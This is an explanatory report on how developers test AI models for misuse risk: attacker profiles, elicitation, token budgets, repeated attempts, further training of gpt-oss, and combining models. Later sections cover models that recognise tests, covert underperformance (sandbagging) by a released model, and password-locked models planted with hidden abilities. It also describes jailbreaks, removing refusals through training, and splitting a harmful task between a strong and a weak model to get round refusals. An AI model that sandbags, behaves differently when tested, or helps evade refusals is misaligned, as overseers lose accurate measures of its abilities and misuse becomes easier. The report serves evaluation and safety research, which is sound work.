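The best-known alternative is a scale that RAND, a US research organisation, published in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A model's weights are its parameters, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. RAND defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched a level of security to each to help companies work out how much security they need against different thieves.

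| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or inside access |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no inside access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no inside access |
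| OC4, standard operations by leading state groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but much better access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the categories to plan how to protect research know-how, and explains that insiders and syndicates are both in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. That grouping makes sense for a company setting a security budget, but someone designing a test of what attackers can do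 with a model would want to treat them separately.

RAND deliberately simplified attackers into a single scale, where each category has all the abilities of those below it. It tells readers to pick the nearest category and adapt it. For misuse, even the nearest category can fit poorly. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory for several months with less than $1,000. Her budget fits RAND's OC1 category and her timeline fits OC3, but the scale doesn't account for the knowledge that makes her dangerous.

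A company can use RAND's description to consider who could steal a model, and Zhang's to consider what a person could do with one. Google DeepMind's policy separates these questions, noting that the people who would gain most from the company's models' help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the models as an OC3 group might.

### Two profiles for one blackout

In the earlier blackout example, a small group of hackers wanted to cut off a region's power for weeks. Here are two other adversaries with the same aim, both invented.

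The first adversary is an engineer with a grudge who works at the power company. He acts alone, has a valid login to the network that runs the equipment, and knows the equipment well, but has never written an exploit. He uses AI through an ordinary app and has three months of evenings and less than $1,000. The second adversary is a team of twenty professional hackers with defined roles, their own servers, $2 million and a year. They build their own software around AI models but know little about power stations.

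Zhang's single row for domain knowledge doesn't quite work here, because the attack needs expertise in both hacking and power engineering, and each adversary has only one. A profile for this harm should list the two separately, which makes the tests quite different.

| | Test for the engineer | Test for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Control engineers from other power companies, with no hacking experience | Professionals whom companies pay to break into their networks, with assigned roles |
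| Time | About 100 hours each over three months | Full-time for as many months as the tester can afford, with a stated estimate for the rest of the year |
| Starting point | Logged in to a copy of the equipment network | Outside a copy of the office network |
| AI and tools | An ordinary subscription | The model inside custom software, with many copies running at once |
| Budget | Under $1,000 | $2 million, or a stated fraction of it |
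| Control group | Similar engineers with the same login and an internet search | Similar professionals with their usual tools and the best AI models already available |

Suppose the model being tested is the earlier exploit-writing model, which gives anyone a 50% chance of building working exploits. Without it, the engineer has a 1% chance at that step, and he can skip the two steps that get an outsider into the equipment network. If his chance of keeping the power off is still 10%, the model raises his overall chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The team could already build exploits 40% of the time and still has to get through both networks, so its overall chance rises only from 1 in 250 to 1 in 200.

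The model makes the engineer fifty times more likely to succeed and the team only 25% more likely. A developer that tested only the team could truthfully report that its model adds little, but would miss the much larger effect on the engineer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate results for each kind of user for this reason. It also warns against dismissing a small relative gain for a state, because a modest improvement may matter a lot to a user that already has specialists, private data and advanced laboratories.

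The engineer may have drawn up a plan before he opened the app, in which case the tester should measure how much the model improves an existing plan. Gupta and colleagues designed their study to separate this from help with a new plan. Some participants planned an attack with the model from the start. Others planned with only a search engine, and some of them came back on a second day to revise their plans with the model. Nobody came back to revise without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having another day to think. A test for the engineer should include a control group that revises its plans without the model.

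### When the stand-in is too weak

No developer is likely to hire twenty hackers for a year before each release, so testers use stand-ins, who are usually less skilled than the adversary and have much less time. For example, a tester might replace the team with a computer science student who has eight hours. Twenty people working 1,800 hours each would put in 36,000 hours, 4,500 times as many as the student.

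The team also has advantages that hours don't measure. It can divide the work, wait for the power company to make a careless mistake, and try something else after a failure. The student may need two hours, a quarter of the session, just to learn how the test environment works. Zhang recommends allowing for this warm-up time, and running several sessions with divided roles when the adversary is a group.

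If a task is too hard for the people standing in for the adversary, the test can miss a large effect. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of completing the attack without the model and a 2% chance with it, a twentyfold increase. With thirty students in each group, there is a slightly better than even chance that nobody in either group succeeds and the report shows no difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial meant to study novices, but low completion in both groups limited what it could show about them.

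Stand-ins may also fail to get the best out of the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), models working alone often did better than the novices using them. An adversary skilled enough to let the model do more of the work could have done better than those novices.

Testing a model with a student in place of a professional hacking team can also make the model look too dangerous. The student may gain a lot from explanations of basic hacking that wouldn't help the professionals at all. If the tester assumes the team would gain as much as the student, the estimate of the model's uplift will be too high. The student's results probably understate what the team could achieve with the model, but they may overstate how much the model would contribute.

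If a student fails to black out the test network in eight hours with the model's help, the tester has learned very little about the team. But if he succeeds, the team could almost certainly do it too, though perhaps it could have done so without the model.

Some improvements to the test are cheaper than hiring the team. Zhang suggests giving participants hints or completed subtasks that approximate what the adversary already knows, so they don't fail at steps the adversary could do without help. A tester could also hire a few professionals for a month instead of many students for a day. Neither method reproduces a year's work by twenty people, so the tester should report how much of the gap remains.

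### Adversaries who acquire what they lack

The main objection to fixed tiers is that real groups don't stay in them. They recruit specialists, buy tools and steal access. RAND's own list of ways to steal a model includes bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired. In the blackout example, a small gang with the exploit-writing model and no inside access has a 1 in 200 chance of success. If it bribes the engineer, it can skip the first two steps, and its chance rises to 1 in 20.

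Zhang treats the six attributes as separate, so that a tester can vary one while holding the others constant. In practice they affect one another, since money buys equipment and time can be spent learning. AI can also supply a technique that nobody in the group could have managed alone, which makes an attacker's skill a weaker guide to the methods it uses. Budget figures can mislead too. RAND points out that a state can reuse hacking tools it has already paid for at much lower cost, so the cost of developing an attack from scratch overstates the cost of the next one.

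One reply is that a stated profile can at least be challenged. If a developer writes "five people, $500,000, no inside access", a police officer can point out that $500,000 is enough to bribe someone. Nobody can tell from "a moderately resourced group" whether the developer considered bribery. Zhang also allows a profile to cover a range of tiers, and expects developers to revise profiles over time. Under the proposal, developers would publish the profiles in their safety policies, and an outside auditor would check that each model's tests matched them. A public register could record the profiles before anyone knew the test results.

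I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but committing to an adversary in advance doesn't make it the right adversary.

A developer could choose a profile that is easy to rule out, and an auditor who only checked the tests against that profile would approve. Someone who knows how such groups operate therefore has to review the profile too. The developer can also estimate each group's chances twice, first with the group's current resources and then with the purchase it would be most likely to make. For a gang that would probably buy an engineer's login, the second test would start with that login.

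## How effort, tools and further training raise a model's capability

Testers who have described the right adversary can still underestimate what that adversary would get out of a model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that people can raise a model's performance after training in many ways, from carefully written prompts to outside tools. Under-elicitation is a test result below what the model could do because the tester didn't do enough of this work. (Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, is a different problem.)

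Suppose testers give the exploit-writing model from the blackout example an hour and one try, and it fails. The hackers let it run all night, give it a copy of the equipment to practise on, and restart it a hundred times. The test therefore understates what the hackers can get the same model to do.

### Refusals, prompts and tools

Evaluators can easily mistake a refusal for inability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was preparing to release. The model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and gave it further training in biology, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. Some of the rise came from the biology training, but the original zero still greatly understated what the model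 could do.

Even adversaries with few resources can often get past a model's refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses the safeguards) or a little extra training. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that developers keep a "low-refusal" version of each model for testing.

Tools also raise capability, but more on some tasks than others. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing its refusals and giving it a web browser. In hacking, the browser hardly helped. Even after training with it, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. A tester has to try the tools the adversary would have on the task the adversary would face, since a result from one field may not hold in another.

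Prompts can supply knowledge the model lacks. In OpenAI's simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. An adversary who already knows the network can give the same hints, so a test without hints would understate what the power company's engineer could do.

When a model fails, the tester also needs to know why. The Forum separates problems that anyone could fix, such as a bad prompt or a broken tool, from limits that would stop a real adversary. Some of gpt-oss's hacking failures came from tool-calling mistakes, which a competent programmer might fix in an afternoon. It also abandoned promising approaches too early, which is much harder to fix from outside.

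### Computing time per task

To save money, testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that an agent can read and write on each task. In March 2026, AISI and the testing company Irregular raised these caps far above the usual level. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard.

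Each time AISI doubled the token budget, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, or between five and six points per doubling. Each further gain of that size therefore takes as many additional tokens as the whole previous budget. A run at the 50-million-token limit still cost only about $10 on average and at most $60, which a criminal could easily afford.

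A larger token budget greatly increases a model's time horizon, which AISI measures as the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a developer had set a threshold at eight hours, the same model would be far below it with the smaller budget and far above it with the larger one.

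Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which may matter most for a serious attack. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

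Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a tester can't correct for a small token budget by adding a fixed amount to every score. AISI finds that, for models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Testing with a small budget therefore understates the latest models' capability and how quickly models are improving.

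The gains vary a great deal outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five public tests with much larger compute budgets than usual. The models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of memory, and submit answers repeatedly.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
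|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because testers already use large budgets for them. But scores on the medical test hardly changed even with over 600 times as many tokens. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it breaks in. A model has no comparable way to find out that its medical advice was wrong.

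A larger budget doesn't always help in cybersecurity either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more hacking challenges as their budgets rose. But on a defensive test, in which agents investigate an attack, the best model used roughly a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones. A developer who assumes that every ability grows with budget will overestimate some abilities.

Testers should run a model at several budgets and publish the whole curve of scores. *CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI system for cybersecurity, says that a hacking score reported without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is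 more reassuring, but testers should check that a time limit or a poor tool didn't flatten it.

### Repeated attempts

An adversary can also start again after a failure, as in the earlier example of a step that works 2% of the time. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of completing a task on each attempt, a tester who makes 10 attempts will see no success 90% of the time, while an adversary who makes 300 will succeed at least once 95% of the time.

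If a model fails a task ten times in a row, the tester can only say with 95% confidence that its chance of success on each attempt is below 26%, because a model with a 26% chance would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. After n failures in a row, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, at 1% each | 95% upper bound on the chance per attempt if all fail |
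|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

To show that an adversary is likely to fail, a tester needs to make far more attempts than the adversary will. If the adversary makes 300 attempts and the tester's own 300 all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be almost 1%, and the adversary would then probably succeed at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the adversary has less than a 10% chance overall, the tester needs about 8,500 attempts, all of them failures. At AISI's average of $10 a run, testing a single task this way would cost $85,000, while the adversary would spend $3,000.

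Few testers will pay for that, but they can learn more from each failure. AISI divides its 20-hour simulated attack into 32 steps and records how many the agent completes. Ten runs that all stop at step 30 are much more worrying than ten that stop at step 3, though both count as zero successes. Testers can also extrapolate. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles.

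This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent. If they aren't, it can overstate or understate the chance of success. A 1% success rate might mean that the model has a 1% chance against every target, or that it always beats one target in a hundred and never beats the rest. In the second case, 300 attempts at one randomly chosen target still have a 1% chance of success. Testers can tell these cases apart by running each task many times instead of once.

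Models tend to repeat themselves. When McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers without telling them whether they were right, more than 90% of the runs on four of the five tests ended because the model kept giving much the same answer. Starting afresh can help. Splitting one token budget among ten separate attempts raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt.

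Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than independent ones would, because an adversary learns from failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added about 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 when the testers told them whether each answer was correct. Hackers often get this kind of feedback, since an exploit either works or doesn't. But someone with 300 different plans for growing a pathogen has no easy way to find the one that works, so counting a success whenever any of the 300 is right would overstate the danger.

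Some adversaries can't retry freely. Wallace and colleagues point out that a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws on its own machines may be able to make hundreds of attempts, but needing that many would probably deter a group trying to stay hidden on a live system. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt then has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before anyone notices, however many times the attacker is willing to try.

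In the blackout example, the hackers can practise building the exploits but not the other steps. Working alone, they had a 1% chance of building them. Suppose they get a model that also has a 1% chance per attempt, and run it 300 times on their own copy of the equipment. Their chance at that step rises to 95%, and the chance that the whole attack works rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. They still get only one try at entering the real network undetected. A threat model should therefore state, for each step, how many times the adversary can try and whether it can tell when it has succeeded.

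### Further training

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so evaluators who test the released version may learn little about the version an adversary ends up using. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the worst that a skilled adversary could do with it.

OpenAI assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This adversary couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one. RAND allows a crime syndicate at most $1 million for a whole operation, so OpenAI's adversary could spend at least that much on computing alone. The adversary was also assumed to have OpenAI's best training methods.

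The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero without much loss of ability. They then made two specialised versions, one that practised biology problems with a web browser and another that practised hacking puzzles with a browser and the usual software tools. They trained both with reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful answers.

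OpenAI compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. It had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in biology and cybersecurity. If the specially trained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, OpenAI could argue that this model was below High too.

In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capability already available for download.

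The extra training raised scores on the professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. The researchers tried other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They say the gains were small because the model's main weaknesses were general ones, such as poor time management, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general skills.

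These results, along with a wider review of threats and safeguards, contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The company gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases, though its researchers shared the worry raised earlier that small increases in risk could add up over many releases.

The comparison with other open-weight models was probably biased against gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't give the others the same extra training. An adversary could have improved those too, so the study may have overstated the marginal risk. The comparison with o3 is less secure, because if OpenAI had misjudged o3, it would have misjudged gpt-oss in the same way, however thorough the extra training was.

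The researchers also acknowledge that they might not have reached the model's limit. Their training data were fairly small, their software was simple, and they didn't restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. One comparison suggested that restoring it wouldn't bring quick gains, but they didn't test this. The finding that extra training hardly improved hacking ability comes from one model in August 2025. It may not hold for later models, so the method is worth repeating on them.

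### Several models used together

An adversary can combine models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt described how someone could split a harmful task into parts. A strong model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult parts that look innocent, and a weaker model that refuses nothing does the rest.

In an invented example, a task has two parts, one difficult but innocent-looking and the other openly harmful. A strong model completes the difficult part 80% of the time but always refuses the harmful part. A weak model completes the difficult part only 5% of the time and the harmful part 80% of the time. Testers who examine each model alone will report success rates on the whole task of 0% for the strong model and 4% for the weak one. An adversary who uses the strong model for the difficult part and the weak model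 for the harmful part will succeed 64% of the time.

The Frontier Model Forum has since warned that testers usually examine models in isolation and may miss combinations in which one model supplies ideas that another can carry out. Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this by testing a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology questions, as a stand-in for an adversary who gets past o3's refusals by jailbreaking it or splitting up the request. But they didn't measure what gpt-oss could do when paired with another model, and they list such pairing among the methods that might have raised its scores.

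A more complete test would pair each new model with the best ones already available, including open-weight models that no longer refuse anything. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever a better model to pair with came out. In the invented example, a new weak model that did the harmful part every time would raise the adversary's chance from 64% to 80%, even though the strong model hadn't changed.

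### Improvements after release

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its developer has finished testing it. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed such improvements in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), including tools, prompting methods and software that lets a model work in steps. They compared the techniques by estimating the increase in training compute that would have given the same gain. This increase was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some. Where a technique involved further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

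Developers now do much of this work themselves before release, which may leave less for others to improve. OpenAI's difficulty in improving gpt-oss at hacking fits that explanation. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models gained less from being split into parallel attempts. But AISI's results show that newer models gain more from larger budgets, so there is still room for improvement.

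Developers also change their models, sometimes without renaming them. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Anyone relying on the test of the older version would have underestimated the newer one.

Cheaper computing has a similar effect, even if nobody improves the model. If 300 attempts cost $3,000 today and the price per token falls by 90%, the same attack costs $300. A group that couldn't afford it when the developer ran its tests may be able to afford it a year later.

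The Forum suggests that developers leave a margin of safety and give each test result an expiry date, after which they must test again. Retesting works well for a hosted model, because the company can add safeguards if the new result is worse. The developer of an open-weight model has to allow for future improvements before publishing it.

### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, released on 10 July 2025, directly addresses under-elicitation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers developers of the most capable models, and Appendix 3.2 deals with elicitation.

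The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which is used to compare eight developers, summarises what signatories must do. They must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match their methods to the capabilities of potential misuse actors and to the way they expect people to use the model. It lists measures such as adjusting computing time and rate limits, adding tools and surrounding software, training the model further, and improving prompts.

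The requirement to match misuse actors can conflict with the requirement to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, because a novice with a chatbot can't use those methods. A company may run a weak test and call it realistic if it cares only about matching the novice, or report abilities that no novice could reach if it cares only about the state of the art.

One sensible way to meet both requirements is to base the resources on the adversary's profile and have skilled testers get the most out of them. For the engineer with a grudge, the testers would try hard to find the best result anyone could get with his subscription and budget.

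### Adversaries without a laboratory's skill

Few adversaries know as much about getting results from models as the people who build them. OpenAI's worst-case study assumed an attacker with training methods that most criminal groups couldn't reproduce. In the biology study described earlier, novices using the models did worse than the models did alone. A developer will overestimate the threat if it expects a typical criminal to match its own best result.

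Some researchers therefore assume a weaker adversary in their tests. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assumed someone with general scientific literacy but no specialist knowledge or laboratory, who can use a model only through its company's commercial service. They still gave this adversary prompts based on expert-written material and an automated system for overcoming refusals. They consider their results a cautious upper bound for a non-expert, who would be unlikely to start with such help.

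An attacker's lack of skill limits some kinds of elicitation more than others. Further training takes expertise, but a longer run mostly takes a little money. AISI's long runs cost $10 each, so even the engineer's $1,000 would buy about a hundred. If each run had a 1% chance of success, he would have a 63% chance of at least one success, provided he could set up the agent and test its work. A developer that gave the model a small token budget because "ordinary criminals aren't experts" would underestimate how many tokens such criminals can afford.

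Novices can also use what skilled people make and share. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. A novice can download a model whose refusals someone else has removed, or software that helps a model hack, without knowing how either works. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore consider the most skilled person who might work on it and share the result, at any time while people still use it.

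A company has more control over a model it hosts. It can refuse to provide further training in dangerous subjects, limit the number of attempts, and close accounts that make suspicious ones. It can reasonably plan for a less skilled adversary, as long as those controls work and nobody steals the model.

Developers can report both figures. Suppose a model completes the exploit-building step 3% of the time with the engineer's subscription and 40% of the time after a laboratory has done its best to improve the result. The 3% is the better estimate of what the engineer can do now. The 40% shows how far he could get if someone else did the difficult work and put it online, and the developer would need a reason to believe this won't happen.

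## When the model underperforms or the test is too easy

Better tools and bigger budgets don't help much if the model does less than it can. They also don't help if the model passes every task, because the tester then learns only that its limit lies somewhere beyond the hardest one. In both cases, the developer may underestimate the model's ability, and running the same test for longer won't correct the error.

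### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model can recognise a test without sandbagging.

Evaluation awareness is now common in ordinary models. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. Companies' system cards suggest it has kept rising. Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 is 43%, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and describes a large increase in Google's new model (*Gemini 4 Argon*). Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek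 V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

Anthropic's 43% comes from automated audits of the model's behaviour. An investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figure isn't comparable with the 20.6%, which came from a different model and method. It also doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test of its biology or hacking skills.

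cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour. For a threat model, this matters more than the rate. Suppose the exploit-writing model from the blackout example recognises 43% of its test runs, and builds a working exploit half the time when it doesn't recognise the test. If recognition makes no difference, the tester measures 50%. If the model succeeds only 20% of the time in the runs it recognises, the tester measures 37%. If it tries harder and succeeds 70% of the time, the tester measures 59%. The same awareness rate fits all three results.

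Comparing runs in which the model recognised the test with runs in which it didn't won't show whether recognition affected its performance, because the most artificial tasks may also be the easiest. It would be better to give the model each task in two versions, one realistic and one that is obviously a test. Making the realistic version convincing takes work. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that a task is a test.

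### Released models that do less than they can

The clearest cases of hidden ability come from experiments in which researchers trained a model to underperform. Ordinary models also have many of the skills needed to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which models lowered their performance to match a weaker system and schemed strategically in invented scenarios. These results show that models could sandbag, but not how often they do so in real tests.

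*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released, did worse than it could on safety research without revealing this. The model earned about 10% of the marks on a grading checklist, against 16% in the comparison. OpenAI didn't see the same thing in GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, so this isn't a clear case of sandbagging. But anyone who took the 10% at face value would still have underestimated the model.

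Hidden ability can also have more ordinary causes. A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, as Taylor and colleagues point out. Or it may train a model to stop refusing, and the model may answer badly instead. That would be a problem for the low-refusal versions that developers use in testing. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail its safety tests on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions.

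### Planting an ability and looking for it

Researchers can't easily check a detection method on an ordinary model, because they don't know whether the model has a hidden ability. So they plant one and see whether anyone can find it.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to give good answers only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover the ability without the password by training the models further.

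Recovering the hidden ability took very little training. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct example was often enough to bring back most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one group of problems also restored ability on others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

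When the examples came from a weak model that was often wrong, the locked model didn't recover its full ability, however many it was given. If testers had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, they could usually recover most of the ability by rewarding those answers, provided the examples weren't too poor.

Rewarding good answers is easier for exploits, which either work or don't, than for new pathogens. If a model's hidden ability exceeds every human expert's, there may be no good examples to train it on.

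### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues, of AISI, Anthropic and the research non-profit FAR.AI, ran the search as a contest between two teams. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, so the blue team couldn't treat all odd behavior as sandbagging.

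In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct examples. The table gives the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was a sandbagger.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
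|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the blue team was right only about Oak. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". A developer who took this advice would have released a model with hidden abilities and held back three harmless ones. The probes had indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms, and the team wasn't confident enough to rely on them.

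Training exposed Cedar, whose scores jumped after one correct example. The blue team also became less suspicious of Maple, but it became less suspicious of Oak too, having run out of time to train it on the hacking puzzles. The team classified two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than the average of 2.5 from coin tosses. Later analysis suggested that with more time the team would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew. Some of the other false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

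Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity may not matter much for a misuse threat model, because a developer who wants to know what criminals could get out of a model can use the higher score whatever caused the rise. The cause matters more if the developer needs to know whether it can trust the model.

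Training on other tasks, where the models weren't sandbagging, did not remove the underperformance. In the 2024 result, training on some problems did unlock others, but the researchers had trained on problems that were themselves locked. A tester shouldn't assume that general training will uncover a narrow hidden ability. The training has to include the dangerous task or a close stand-in for it.

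The games can't give a reliable detection rate, since they involved one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice round. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. The red team had also trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about it. A model that devised its own plan to sandbag might be easier to catch, because the plan could appear in its written reasoning, or harder, if it resisted the further training.

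### Running out of hard tasks

A model that does its best can still exceed what a test is able to measure. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI agents, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, and then gives the same tasks to agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to how long the task takes a person. In simplified form, the chance of success is

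1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can't determine the upper end of this curve without tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people at least eight hours and only five take at least 16. The next month, it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

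Even if a model completes all five of the longest tasks, the 95% lower bound on its success rate at that length is only 55%, and the result doesn't measure its performance on longer tasks. Running the same tasks again adds limited information. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so METR would have needed new tasks to learn much more.

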